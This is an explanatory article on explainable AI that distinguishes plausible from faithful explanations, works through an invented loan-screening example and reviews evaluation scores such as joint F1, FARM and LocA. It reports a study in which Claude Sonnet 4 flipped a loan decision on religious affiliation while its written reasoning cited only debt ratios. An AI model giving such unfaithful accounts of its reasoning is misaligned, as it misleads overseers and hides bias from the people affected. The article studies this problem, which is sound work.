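# Why a reasonable explanation may still be unfaithful: telling the quality of a system from the quality of its explanations

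## What is a self-explaining system, and what can be asked of its explanation?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to tell people why an AI system gave a particular output. This is difficult largely because the systems are so big. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ResNet, a popular image classifier that has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to label a single picture. A list of all those operations would be complete but unusable, so any explanation that a person can read has to leave out nearly everything.

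A *self-explaining* system produces explanations of its own decisions. For example, a program that answers questions about photographs may add a sentence beginning with "because", and a chatbot will usually give reasons for an answer if a user asks for them. Gilpin and colleagues, who used the less common name "explanation-producing", noticed that anyone who judges such an explanation is judging the system and its explanation together. This problem, called *evaluation coupling*, is hard to state precisely without first describing the parts of a self-explaining system.

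### The parts of a loan decision

Suppose a lender uses a system that screens loan applications and explains each decision in a sentence. One applicant asks for $12,000 to replace a van. According to her application, she earns $3,000 a month, pays $1,350 a month on existing debts, missed two card payments last year, has worked for the same employer for six years and lives in a district called Northgate. The lender's written policy is to refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income, and hers come to 45 percent. The system turns her down and writes: "Declined because payments on existing debt take up 45 percent of monthly income."

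The *answer* is the refusal. The *decision process* is the computation that leads from the application to the answer. In a neural network, this is a long series of multiplications and additions, in which the debts, the district and even the spelling of the employer's name may all affect the answer. The *explanation generator* is whatever produces the sentence of reasons. It could be a separate module, an extra output on the deciding network, or the same language model that made the decision (a network that has learned to continue text, a word or a piece of a word at a time), which goes on to write the reasons. The lender's staff see the answer and the sentence of reasons, but not the decision process.

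### Forms of explanation

An explanation can take forms other than a sentence of reasons. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of textual explanations and sorts them into highlights, free text and structured explanations.

A highlight is a part of the input that accounts for the prediction. On the loan application, the system might mark the words "pays $1,350 a month on existing debts" and "missed two card payments". Researchers usually want highlights to be short and *sufficient*, meaning that the marked words alone would lead to the same answer. Some also want them to be *comprehensive*, meaning that the unmarked words alone would not lead to that answer. If the system would still decline the application with both marked phrases deleted, the highlight is not comprehensive.

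When the input is long, highlights can be whole sentences, called evidence or supporting facts. HotpotQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions, has sentence-level highlights, and Wiegreffe and Marasović list it with nearly 113,000 annotated instances. The lender's file might contain a bank statement, a credit report, a letter from the employer and the policy, and the system would pick out the line on monthly debt payments and the line that sets the 40 percent limit. If it also arranged these lines as steps towards the refusal, it would produce a structured explanation of the type that Wiegreffe and Marasović call a chain of facts.

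Free text is not limited to the wording of the input. In one of their examples, the first sentence describes a racing dog running on a track and the second has the dog running around its yard. A person explained the conflict by noting that a race track is not usually in someone's yard, which neither sentence states. Similarly, the loan system's sentence gives a figure of 45 percent that is nowhere in the application. Free text can therefore express reasoning that no set of marked words could. The loan system writes its sentence after the decision.

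A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. For the van loan it might be: "Income is $3,000 and debt payments are $1,350, which is 45 percent. The limit is 40 percent. Six years with one employer is a point in her favour but does not change the limit. Decline." A justification written after the answer could have almost identical wording.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) shows three kinds of explanation for the same short product review, namely a chain of thought, a list of important words and a counterfactual explanation. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the answer. For example, the loan system might write that it would have approved the application if the debt payments had been $1,000 a month.

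People can also produce explanations in most of these forms. A *gold explanation* is one that a person wrote or marked and that researchers use as the standard for scoring a system's explanation. The lender could create some by asking an experienced underwriter to mark the decisive phrases in a few hundred old applications. She would mark the phrases on which she would have based her own decision, and she may never have seen the system.

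### Self-explaining and post-hoc explanation

Self-explaining systems are usually contrasted with *post-hoc* explanation. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two by whether the explanation arises as part of making the prediction or needs a further operation afterwards. The simplest self-explaining system is a decision tree, a branching list of questions with an answer at the end of each branch. If the lender used one, the path from "Are debt payments above 40 percent of income?" to "Decline" would be both the computation and the explanation.

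LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, explains a decision using only the system's outputs. It alters the application in many small ways, records the system's decision each time, and fits a weighted sum of features that approximates the system's behavior on similar applications. The weights are the explanation.

The vocabulary is not settled. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) calls a decision tree *intrinsically* interpretable, because its structure is the explanation, and reserves "self-explaining" for a model that outputs both a prediction and an explanation of it. The loan system is self-explaining in this sense. It outputs a sentence of reasons, which need not match the computation in the way that a path through a decision tree does. Even for models with an intrinsic design, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg,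 2020) treats interpretability as a claim that someone still has to verify.

When a system generates text, self-explaining and post-hoc explanations become harder to tell apart. Gilpin and colleagues describe a question-answering network that makes a decision and then writes an explanation from it, so the explanation is both the system's own and post-hoc. In a language model, deciding and explaining are even harder to separate because the same learned weights do both. Madsen and colleagues see some promise in this, because a model that explains itself could in principle draw on all of the logic behind its prediction, although in 2024 they found little evidence that models do so. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, see it as a reason for doubt, because they think the model writes its explanation by the same process that produced the prediction and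 has no separate access to information about that process. They add that asking for an explanation may change the decision. Some applicants may therefore get a different answer if the lender switches on the sentence of reasons.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a causal test: a method is intrinsic if its readable parts lie on the path that computes the output, so that changing them directly changes the output. A sentence written after the refusal fails this test because editing it cannot change the decision. A chain of thought might pass, but coming before the answer does not guarantee that it does. When the model writes "Decline", its input still includes the whole application as well as its own reasoning, so the answer may depend on the application and very little on the reasoning. The survey notes a similar difficulty with hybrid designs, in which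 some information reaches the output without passing through the readable part.

A system has *answer-explanation dependence* when its answer depends on what its explanation cites. Some papers also call this property "coupling", which makes it easy to confuse with evaluation coupling. A designer would want answer-explanation dependence, whereas evaluation coupling makes the result harder to judge.

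### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, which earlier work had often conflated. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, called the decision process above. Their example is a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations. Its explanations are likely to sound right, but its training doesn't guarantee that they describe the model.

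Gilpin and colleagues called plausibility "reasonableness" and defined it as how well an explanation matches human expectations. Other authors write "persuasiveness" for plausibility and "fidelity" for faithfulness. The distinction has carried over to language models with little change, as in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) and the work of Herrewijnen and colleagues.

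Plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a medical explanation full of technical terms may convince a layperson while a doctor spots its flaw. The van buyer and a senior underwriter could likewise disagree about how convincing the same one-sentence explanation is, and each would be accurately reporting their own reaction.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a group of similar inputs, and whether that is faithful enough for the intended use. The loan system's explanations might match its decision process closely for salaried applicants but poorly for self-employed ones. Even a good explanation will omit factors that had little weight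 in the decision.

Faithfulness is easily confused with giving a good argument for the answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition in which the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu warns against this, since what counts as a good argument for solving a task has nothing to do with how a particular model solved it. For example, the sentence "Declined because payments on existing debt take up 45 percent of monthly income" makes two claims. The first is about the applicant's debt payments, and anyone with the file and a calculator can check it. The second is that the system declined the application for this reason, and the file contains no evidence about that.

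### A right answer for the wrong reason

Two further qualities belong to the system rather than its explanation. Its answer can be *correct*, which for the loan system means that it matches what the written policy gives on the applicant's true figures. Its decision process can be *sound*, meaning that it uses considerations a competent judge would accept. A system can have one quality without the other. For example, if a clerk types $1,350 where the applicant pays only $350, a sound process will wrongly turn her down.

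The opposite case is more important. Suppose the network learned from old records in which the lender had refused most applicants from Northgate, and now does the same. It declines the van buyer because of her address. It would have approved her at any other address, and reducing her debts would not help while she lives in Northgate. The answer is still correct, because the policy requires a refusal at 45 percent. The sentence of reasons is also convincing, because an underwriter who checks it will find that the payments do come to 45 percent and that the limit is 40. But the network based its decision on her address rather than her debts, so the process is unsound and the explanation is unfaithful, even though both the answer and the sentence would pass inspection.

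If the network and the refusal stay the same but the generator writes "Declined because the applicant lives in Northgate," the explanation becomes faithful, but no underwriter would accept it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up, makes this independence part of the definition of plausibility, which is being convincing whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the interpretation is faithful.

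The example is invented, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a close counterpart. The paper tested seven language models as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. Two versions of one application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, rejected one and approved the other. Its written reasoning never cited religion as a factor. Both times it discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which it treated as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. Over all the applications the effect of religion was small, 3.7 percentage points in favour of minority-religion applicants, so the pair does not show that religion decided most cases.

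Arcuschin and colleagues could connect the changed decision to religion because it was the only thing they had deliberately changed. Many experiments go further and use a *planted cue*, a feature that experimenters add to the input or the training data so that they know what may have driven the decision. More generally, an *intervention test* changes the input, the explanation or the model and checks whether behaviour changes as the explanation implies. In an example from *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), inserting the word "grayish" reversed a model's classification, but the model's subsequent explanation did not mention the word. *Simulatability* is how well an observer who has read the explanation can predict the system's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), measure it by comparing the predictions other models make with and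 without the explanation.

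## Why can judging an explanation's reasonableness not show which part is at fault?

An underwriter who reads "Declined because payments on existing debt take up 45 percent of monthly income" sees the combined output of the decision process and the explanation generator. If the sentence seems sensible to her, the lender would like to conclude both that the network decides well and that the sentence describes how it decides. In their survey, Gilpin and colleagues argued that a single opinion cannot support both conclusions.

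### The argument and its four cases

Researchers can check how closely a simple proxy model imitates a network by running both on the same inputs and counting the disagreements. But when a system writes its own explanations, researchers usually compare them with human-written ones or ask people to rate them. Both methods measure how well an explanation meets human expectations, and because the system produced the explanation, the result also depends on what the system did.

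Suppose the underwriter reads "Declined because the applicant lives in Northgate," which seems unreasonable. The network may have refused the van buyer because of her address, in which case the decision process is at fault and the generator reported the reason accurately. Or the network may have refused her because of her debts, and the generator gave a false reason. The underwriter cannot tell which happened, because the explanation is the same in both cases.

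A reasonable explanation doesn't show which part is at fault either. Gilpin and colleagues point out that an unfaithful explanation generator can produce a reasonable description even if the system is using unreasonable rules. This happened when the network refused the van buyer because of her address, but the explanation cited her debts.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) had already made the half of the argument about unreasonable explanations in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced a method that divides the credit for a network's output among the parts of its input. They reported that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a faulty model from a faulty attribution method. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, for example, the method gives some of the credit to the leaf. The network may have used the leaf as a clue, in which case the attribution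 is correct even though it looks wrong.

Several later works describe the same difficulty. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) calls it the non-identifiability of the "source of error". According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), readers cannot tell from a single visual inspection whether an explanation method has failed or has correctly exposed a bug in the model. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, found the problem in nearly every type of evaluation he reviewed. He believed that no earlier study had highlighted it, but at least Sundararajan and colleagues and Gilpin and colleagues had done so.

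These authors mostly worry about explanations that look bad. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) cites Gilpin and colleagues on this point and also covers only unreasonable explanations. Reasonable ones are probably more dangerous, since few people investigate an explanation that looks fine. Researchers also commonly offer such explanations as evidence. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods and found that one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, typically individual examples that looked convincing.

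The table below applies the argument to the van buyer's refusal. Each cell gives sentences the generator might write and the verdict an underwriter would probably reach on them.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound process** (refuses her because of her debts) | "Debt payments take up 45 percent of income": reasonable | "Two missed card payments": reasonable. "Six years with one employer": unreasonable |
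| **Unsound process** (refuses her because of her address) | "Lives in Northgate": unreasonable | "Debt payments take up 45 percent of income": reasonable. "Six years with one employer": unreasonable |

Even if the underwriter never misjudges, each verdict rules out only one of the four cells. "Reasonable" rules out a faithful account of an unsound process, and "unreasonable" rules out a faithful account of a sound one. The sentence about debt payments appears both where the process is sound and the explanation is faithful, and where the process is unsound and the explanation is unfaithful.

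Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, published a similar table but filled in one cell differently. They expected an unfaithful explanation of a plausible model to score badly on plausibility. That would be right if unfaithful explanations were mostly noise, like a heat map (a picture that colours the input by importance) with random patches. A bad score is less likely for a generator that writes fluent English, because a false reason can easily be plausible.

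Wang and Wang also built a case that probably belongs in the bottom left cell. They took VGG-16, an image classifier, and left its weights random instead of training it. They then altered each test image, too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network more likely to give the correct label. The untrained network labelled 99.96 percent of the altered images correctly, while a trained copy labelled 72 percent of the originals correctly. They drew heat maps for both networks with Grad-CAM, a method that marks the regions of an image that contributed to a label. The trained network's maps picked out the objects precisely, but the untrained network's maps looked so poor that a viewer would blame Grad-CAM. Wang and Wang think this would be unfair, because the maps may be faithful to a process that makes no sense to people.

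### Swapping the system

A thought experiment in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) shows why closer reading would not help the underwriter. Suppose an explanation faithfully describes how system A reached a decision and also convinces a user that the decision is correct. If system B, which reaches its decision differently, replaces A and the explanation stays the same, the user will find it just as convincing. But the explanation is no longer faithful, because it doesn't describe how B reached its decision. Schuff and colleagues conclude that one score cannot capture both how faithful an explanation is and how convincing it is.

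The lender could do this by accident. If it replaced a network that relies on debts with one that relies on addresses, and left the sentence-writing module unchanged, the underwriters would keep approving the explanations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* makes a related point about human-marked standards: the true explanation depends on the input and the model, but a person marking an image looks only at the input and its correct label.

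Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise researchers not to use human judgements of an explanation's quality to test its faithfulness. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, they argue, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also advise against using human-provided gold labels, which reflect a person's view of what the model should have done. An explanation method should work for the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that an explanation can faithfully describe the reasoning behind a wrong prediction.

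This advice still allows people to take other roles. For example, an underwriter can read an explanation, predict how the system will treat a slightly different applicant, and then run the system to check. She is then observing the system's behavior rather than judging whether the explanation sounds reasonable.

The swap shows that an explanation's plausibility and faithfulness can differ, but it doesn't show how often they do. In practice, they might usually match.

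### A numerical model

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much the lender could learn from a verdict of "reasonable." Suppose the decision process is sound in 80 percent of cases, the explanation is faithful in 50 percent, and the two are independent. Underwriters find a faithful explanation reasonable 95 percent of the time if the process was sound and 5 percent of the time if it was not. They find an unfaithful explanation reasonable 90 percent of the time whether or not the process was sound, because the generator is good at writing sensible sentences. For 1,000 decisions, this gives the following counts.

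| Process | Explanation | Decisions | Look reasonable | Look unreasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Faithful | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| Sound | Unfaithful | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| Unsound | Faithful | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Unsound | Unfaithful | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| **All** | | **1,000** | **835** | **165** |

So 83.5 percent of the explanations look reasonable. A manager would probably be pleased with this figure, even though half of the explanations are false accounts of the decision.

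Of the 835 reasonable explanations, 385 are faithful, or about 46 percent. The underwriter should put the chance that an explanation is faithful at 50 percent before reading it, and slightly lower after finding it reasonable. Of the 165 unreasonable explanations, 115 are faithful, or about 70 percent. This is because the generator's unfaithful explanations look reasonable 90 percent of the time, while its faithful ones look reasonable only 77 percent of the time, since they sometimes report an unsound decision.

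The 165 unreasonable explanations also show how hard it is to assign blame. Only the process is at fault in 95 of them, only the generator in 40, and both in 10. In the remaining 20, neither is at fault, and the underwriter has misjudged a faithful account of a sound decision.

The lender has most reason to worry about the 200 unsound decisions. Underwriters find the explanation reasonable in 95 of these cases, and 90 of those 95 explanations are unfaithful. Unsound decisions that get past a reader therefore nearly always come with an unfaithful explanation.

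All of this assumes that someone already knows the rates of soundness and faithfulness. The lender knows only that 83.5 percent of the explanations look reasonable, and it wants to work backwards. Write *s* for the share of decisions that are sound, *f* for the share of explanations that are faithful and *r* for the share that look reasonable. Then:

r = f × [0.95s + 0.05(1 − s)] + 0.90 × (1 − f)

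This is one equation with two unknowns, so many different systems produce the same *r*. Four of them are:

| Sound decisions | Faithful explanations | Explanations that look reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 100% | 83.5% |
| 80% | 50% | 83.5% |
| 30% | 11% | 83.5% |
| 0% | 8% | 83.5% |

The lender can believe every explanation from the system in the top row and use the bad ones to find the 13 percent of decisions that are unsound. The system in the third row decides badly most of the time and should not be in use. The underwriters' approval rate would be 83.5 percent for both systems, and collecting more ratings would only make that figure more precise.

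### What a separate measure of faithfulness adds

The lender can escape this difficulty if it measures faithfulness in some other way. Suppose intervention tests on a sample of decisions show that 50 percent of the explanations are faithful. Out of 1,000 decisions, the 500 unfaithful explanations should contribute 450 reasonable ones. That leaves 385 reasonable explanations among the 500 faithful ones, or 77 percent. Among faithful explanations the rate would be 95 percent if every decision were sound and 5 percent if none were. A rate of 77 percent lies four-fifths of the way from 5 to 95, so 80 percent of the decisions are sound. As a formula:

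s = [(r − 0.90(1 − f)) / f − 0.05] / 0.90

A moderate error in measuring faithfulness would not change the result much. If measured faithfulness had been 40 percent, the estimate of soundness would have been 76 percent, and at 60 percent it would have been 82 percent.

The other rates matter more. The lender has to know how often unfaithful explanations look reasonable, and if it used 95 percent instead of the true 90, its estimate of soundness would fall from 80 percent to 74. The estimate is far more sensitive to errors in this rate when few explanations are faithful. For the system with 30 percent soundness and 11 percent faithfulness, an error of one percentage point in the rate shifts the estimate by about nine points. If no explanations are faithful, the ratings contain no information about soundness.

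Faithfulness is hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. In practice the lender would have a range for *f*, and therefore a range for *s*. Even a wide range would be more informative than the approval rate alone, which is compatible with any level of soundness from 0 to 87 percent.

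### Which results depend on the assumed numbers

Different rates would change the figures in the table of four systems, but the ambiguity would remain. As long as some explanations are faithful and some are not, and faithful explanations of sound decisions look more reasonable than faithful explanations of unsound ones, a change in soundness can offset a change in faithfulness.

The finding that a verdict of "reasonable" lowers the chance of faithfulness is more fragile, because it holds only if unfaithful explanations look reasonable more often, on average, than faithful ones do. If the generator's unfaithful explanations looked reasonable only 70 percent of the time, the verdict would raise the chance of faithfulness from 50 percent to 52. It would also raise the chance, to 51 percent, if the process were sound in 98 percent of cases, because faithful explanations would then rarely reveal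 a flaw. Whether the verdict raises or lowers the estimate, the change is small in all of these cases.

The 95 percent figure for unsound decisions with reasonable explanations depends on the generator, but not on how many decisions are unsound. If 90 percent of all explanations were faithful, about two-thirds of the reasonable explanations of unsound decisions would be unfaithful, and if 99 percent were faithful, about 15 percent would be unfaithful.

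The least realistic assumption is that faithfulness and soundness are independent. If a generator tends to cite the lender's policy whatever the network did, its explanations will be true more often when the network follows the policy, and so faithful more often for sound decisions. Suppose they are faithful for 60 percent of sound decisions and 10 percent of unsound ones, which still averages 50 percent. Judging an explanation reasonable then barely changes the chance that it is faithful. But among reasonable explanations of unsound decisions, the decisions the lender most needs to understand, more than 99 percent are now unfaithful.

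### A useful explanation that reports nothing true

Many studies of systems that assist human decision-makers judge explanations by how well users perform with them, rather than by whether they look reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to show that user performance cannot establish faithfulness either.

An imaginary system gives an answer about a text and marks some of its words as important. It marks random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. The marks have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Users find highlighted content words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they tend to accept the correct answers and reject the wrong ones, and their performance improves even though every explanation is false.

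The example is extreme, as Jacovi and Goldberg say, and it doesn't explain how a real system would detect which of its answers were wrong. But they argue that any correlation between the plausibility of explanations and the correctness of answers will improve users' performance, whether or not the explanations are faithful. An improvement is therefore evidence of that correlation. The correlation may be enough for someone who only needs to know when to rely on an answer, and the random highlights would be a good product for that purpose.

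It would not be enough for other users. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here, because the explanation's faithfulness has legal consequences. Suppose the explanation cites the defendant's earlier convictions, but the model relied on his neighbourhood. The judge would have no reason to discount the prediction, and the defence would spend its time disputing the wrong factor.

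Models of this type were already in use when Gilpin and colleagues wrote their survey. It opens with COMPAS, a widely used criminal risk assessment tool, and cites a 2016 analysis that found its predictions unreliable and racially biased. An explanation generator trained to sound reasonable could have made such a bias harder to find.

### Is plausibility still some evidence?

A reasonable explanation may still make it more likely that the system works properly, even if it isn't conclusive evidence. It does in the numerical model, where 740 of the 835 decisions with reasonable explanations came from a sound process. Judging an explanation reasonable therefore raises the chance of a sound process from 80 percent to 89 percent, while judging it unreasonable lowers the chance to 36 percent.

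The strength of this evidence depends on how often the generator is faithful. The next table varies that rate while keeping soundness at 80 percent and all the other rates as before.

| Share of explanations that are faithful | Chance of a sound process after "reasonable" | Chance of a sound process after "unreasonable" |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 19% |
| 50% | 89% | 36% |
| 10% | 82% | 67% |

If the generator is faithful 95 percent of the time, the objection is largely correct, and the underwriter can treat the sentence as a report of what happened and judge the decision by it. If it is faithful only 10 percent of the time, a reasonable explanation should hardly change her mind. She therefore needs to know which row applies to her generator, and she can't learn that from how reasonable the explanations are. She needs other evidence, such as intervention tests or a design in which someone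 has verified that the explanation is the computation.

People also reason in the other direction, assuming that the system is sound and taking a reasonable explanation as evidence that the explanation method works. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, observed that researchers commonly validate explanation methods on real neural networks by assuming that the networks behave reasonably. Even if every decision is sound, with the rates used so far, finding an explanation reasonable raises the chance that it is faithful only from 50 percent to 51, because unfaithful explanations look reasonable almost as often as faithful ones.

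The inference would be much stronger if unfaithful explanations usually looked bad. If they looked reasonable only 10 percent of the time, the same verdict would raise the chance of faithfulness from 50 percent to about 90. This could be true of a heat map method that produces scattered dots when it fails. But even heat maps can look right for the wrong reason. Nauta and colleagues describe work showing that some closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using the classifier. The objects in the picture have edges, so the map seems to highlight the objects. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) concludes that checking only whether explanations seem coherent for the task is an unreliable way to verify faithfulness.

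There is even less reason to trust a reasonable explanation as faithful when it comes from a text generator. Gilpin and colleagues report that the generators they reviewed were trained on human-written explanations. This training makes a larger share of unfaithful explanations look reasonable, and that share has to be low for plausibility to count as evidence of faithfulness.

Choosing between generators by plausibility makes this worse. Suppose the lender tests two generators on the same network, which is sound in 80 percent of cases. Underwriters find 77 percent of the explanations reasonable from a generator that is always faithful, and 90 percent from one that never is. A lender that chooses by these ratings will buy the second generator, and will then never get a faithful explanation when the network refuses an applicant because of their address.

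Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to present a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations, and worse to optimize an explanation to hide undesirable attributes of the system. The lender in this example intends neither, but its generator still hides such attributes. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* also treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because a person who asks an AI system for an explanation wants to understand the decision rather than be persuaded that it is correct.

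## How do common scores mix the quality of the answer with the quality of the explanation?

The lender may want a quicker and more consistent measure than underwriters' opinions of each explanation. Researchers often score a system's explanations by comparing them with gold explanations.

### Overlap with gold explanations

Suppose the system explains a decision by picking out lines from the applicant's file, and an underwriter has already marked the lines she would rely on. *Precision* is the share of the system's lines that she also marked. *Recall* is the share of her lines that the system picked. F1 combines the two:

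F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the van buyer, the underwriter marks the line on monthly debt payments and the line that sets the 40 percent limit. If the system picks the employer's letter and the line on debt payments, precision and recall are both one half, so F1 is 0.5. Scores for free text work similarly. BLEU, for example, counts the short runs of words that an explanation shares with human-written ones.

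Now suppose an electrician applies, and his debt payments take up only 30 percent of his income. The underwriter marks the same two lines, this time as grounds for approval, but the network refuses him because he lives in Northgate. If the system picks out his address, the explanation is faithful and could help the lender find the fault, but it gets an F1 of 0. If the system picks out the two lines about debt, the explanation gets an F1 of 1, although those lines had no effect on the refusal and don't support it.

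This happens because the gold explanation is an argument for the gold answer. When a system gives a different answer, a faithful explanation is unlikely to match it, so the system loses marks for the wrong answer and again for accurately explaining how it got there. A faithful explanation can also score badly when the answer is correct. The van buyer's refusal was correct, but a faithful explanation citing her address would still have an F1 of 0.

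Danilevsky and colleagues counted how researchers had evaluated explanations in 50 papers from the main language-processing conferences of the seven years up to 2020. In 32 of the papers, there was no standardized evaluation or only an informal look at examples. The most common formal method was comparison with ground truth, used in 12 papers, while nine used human evaluation and some used both. Many of the researchers did not state which quality they were evaluating, so a high score could have been meant to show that an explanation was faithful or only that it was comprehensible.

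### Silent and unused facts

HotpotQA became a test case for these scores because it has gold annotations for both answers and explanations. Each question comes with the opening paragraphs of ten Wikipedia articles, of which two are needed and eight are distractions. A system must answer the question and mark the sentences that support its answer. The public leaderboard ranks systems by *joint F1*, which is calculated for each question by multiplying answer precision by explanation precision, doing the same for recall, and combining the two products into an F1 score.

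One question asks for the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. The gold explanation has two sentences, one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari Desert and one giving the Kalahari's area as 900,000 square kilometres. A system answered correctly, but for its explanation it selected the first sentence and an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi. Its joint F1 for the question is 0.5, but a user can't check the answer from this explanation because it doesn't give the desert's area.

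Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) used this example in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* to introduce two faults they found when reading the outputs of existing systems. *Silent facts* are sentences that a system uses but leaves out of its explanation, like the one giving the Kalahari's area. *Unused facts* are sentences that it includes in its explanation even though they are unrelated to its answer. In the systems they examined, one part of the network predicted the answer and another predicted the supporting sentences. Each part was trained to match its own gold annotation, and nothing required the two to agree.

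These systems lacked "coupling", Schuff and colleagues' term for dependence between the answer and the explanation. They tried to strengthen it in two ways. Their Select & Forget design first predicts which sentences are relevant, then replaces the network's internal representations of all the others with zeros, so the answer has to come from what remains. They also added a regularizer, a training penalty whose size depends on whether the answer is right and whether the explanation is the gold one. A right answer with the gold explanation receives no penalty.

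The penalty was meant to encourage explanations that fit the predicted answer, whether or not that answer was right. However, in the best settings the paper lists, a wrong answer appears to receive a smaller penalty with the gold explanation (2.02) than with any other (3.10). For wrong answers, training therefore still favoured the sentences a person had marked.

### FARM and LocA

Schuff and colleagues also proposed two scores that need no gold annotations. The *fact-removal score*, FARM, is an intervention test. The researchers delete up to four of the sentences that the system marked, starting with those it rated most relevant, and run the system again. The share of answers that change is c_rel. They then repeat the test with up to four sentences that the system did not mark, which gives c_irr. The score is:

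FARM = c_rel / (1 + c_irr)

A system that used only the sentences it marked should get a FARM score of 1, because deleting those sentences should change its answer and deleting others should not. For Schuff and colleagues' baseline, an earlier system, deleting marked sentences changed 77.06 percent of answers and deleting unmarked ones changed 16.39 percent. Its score is therefore 0.7706 / (1 + 0.1639), or 0.662.

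The *answer-location score*, LocA, checks whether the answer lies within the explanation. With *I* answers inside the marked sentences, *O* answers outside them and *A* answers in total, it is:

LocA = I / (A + O)

Of every 100 baseline answers, 67.48 lay inside and 11.55 outside. The rest count as neither, for example because the answer came from an article's title. LocA is therefore 67.48 / (100 + 11.55), or 60.5 percent.

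The table gives the results for the baseline and the redesigned systems, in percent.

| | Baseline | Select & Forget | Regularizer | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 | 63.8 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 60.6 |
| Explanation F1 | 79.3 | 80.1 | 75.6 | 77.5 |
| Joint F1 | 52.5 | 50.7 | 49.7 | 49.0 |
| FARM | 66.2 | 75.5 | 73.3 | 76.6 |
| LocA | 60.5 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 75.6 |

With both changes, joint F1 fell from 52.5 to 49.0, while FARM rose from 66.2 to 76.6 and LocA from 60.5 to 75.6. The leaderboard would rank this system last of the four, although its answers depend most on the sentences it marks.

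FARM and LocA also have weaknesses. A system whose answer changed after every deletion would still have a FARM score of 50 percent. If two sentences contain the same information, deleting one may leave the answer unchanged even though the system had used that sentence. LocA is easier to inflate, because a system that marks every sentence will nearly always have the answer inside its explanation. The regularizer pushed the system towards marking more sentences. The system's recall rose from 85 to 93 percent and its precision fell from 78 to 67 percent.

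FARM also shows that Select & Forget did not fully separate the marked sentences from the rest. Deleting sentences it had supposedly forgotten still changed 13.9 percent of its answers. Perhaps some information from those sentences had already reached the representations of the marked ones, or the deletions changed which sentences the system selected.

### Could users judge the answers better?

Schuff and colleagues then ran a user study with 40 participants. Each saw 25 questions with answers and explanations from one of four sources: the baseline, Select & Forget, the regularized system or the gold annotations. The study left out the system with both changes. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and rated their own certainty, their trust in the system and the helpfulness of the explanations. The researchers discarded about 12 percent of the responses because the participant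 already knew the answer or because the response time suggested that they had skipped the explanation or been interrupted.

The share of correct judgements was 10.8 percent higher for the regularized system than for the baseline, and 9.2 percent higher for Select & Forget. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers, with reductions of 6.4 percent for the regularized system and 9.3 percent for Select & Forget. They overestimated the baseline's accuracy by 2.9 percent and the regularized system's by 0.9 percent, but underestimated Select & Forget's by 6.4 percent.

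Joint F1 ranked the three systems in the reverse of their order by users' correct judgements. FARM and LocA ranked them correctly by how rarely users accepted a wrong answer. That match is weak support for the new scores, since three systems have only six possible orders and an unrelated score would match one time in six. The evidence that joint F1 can mislead is stronger, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that a higher score need not help users.

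Better judgements by users don't establish faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights showed. FARM comes closer, since it is an intervention test.

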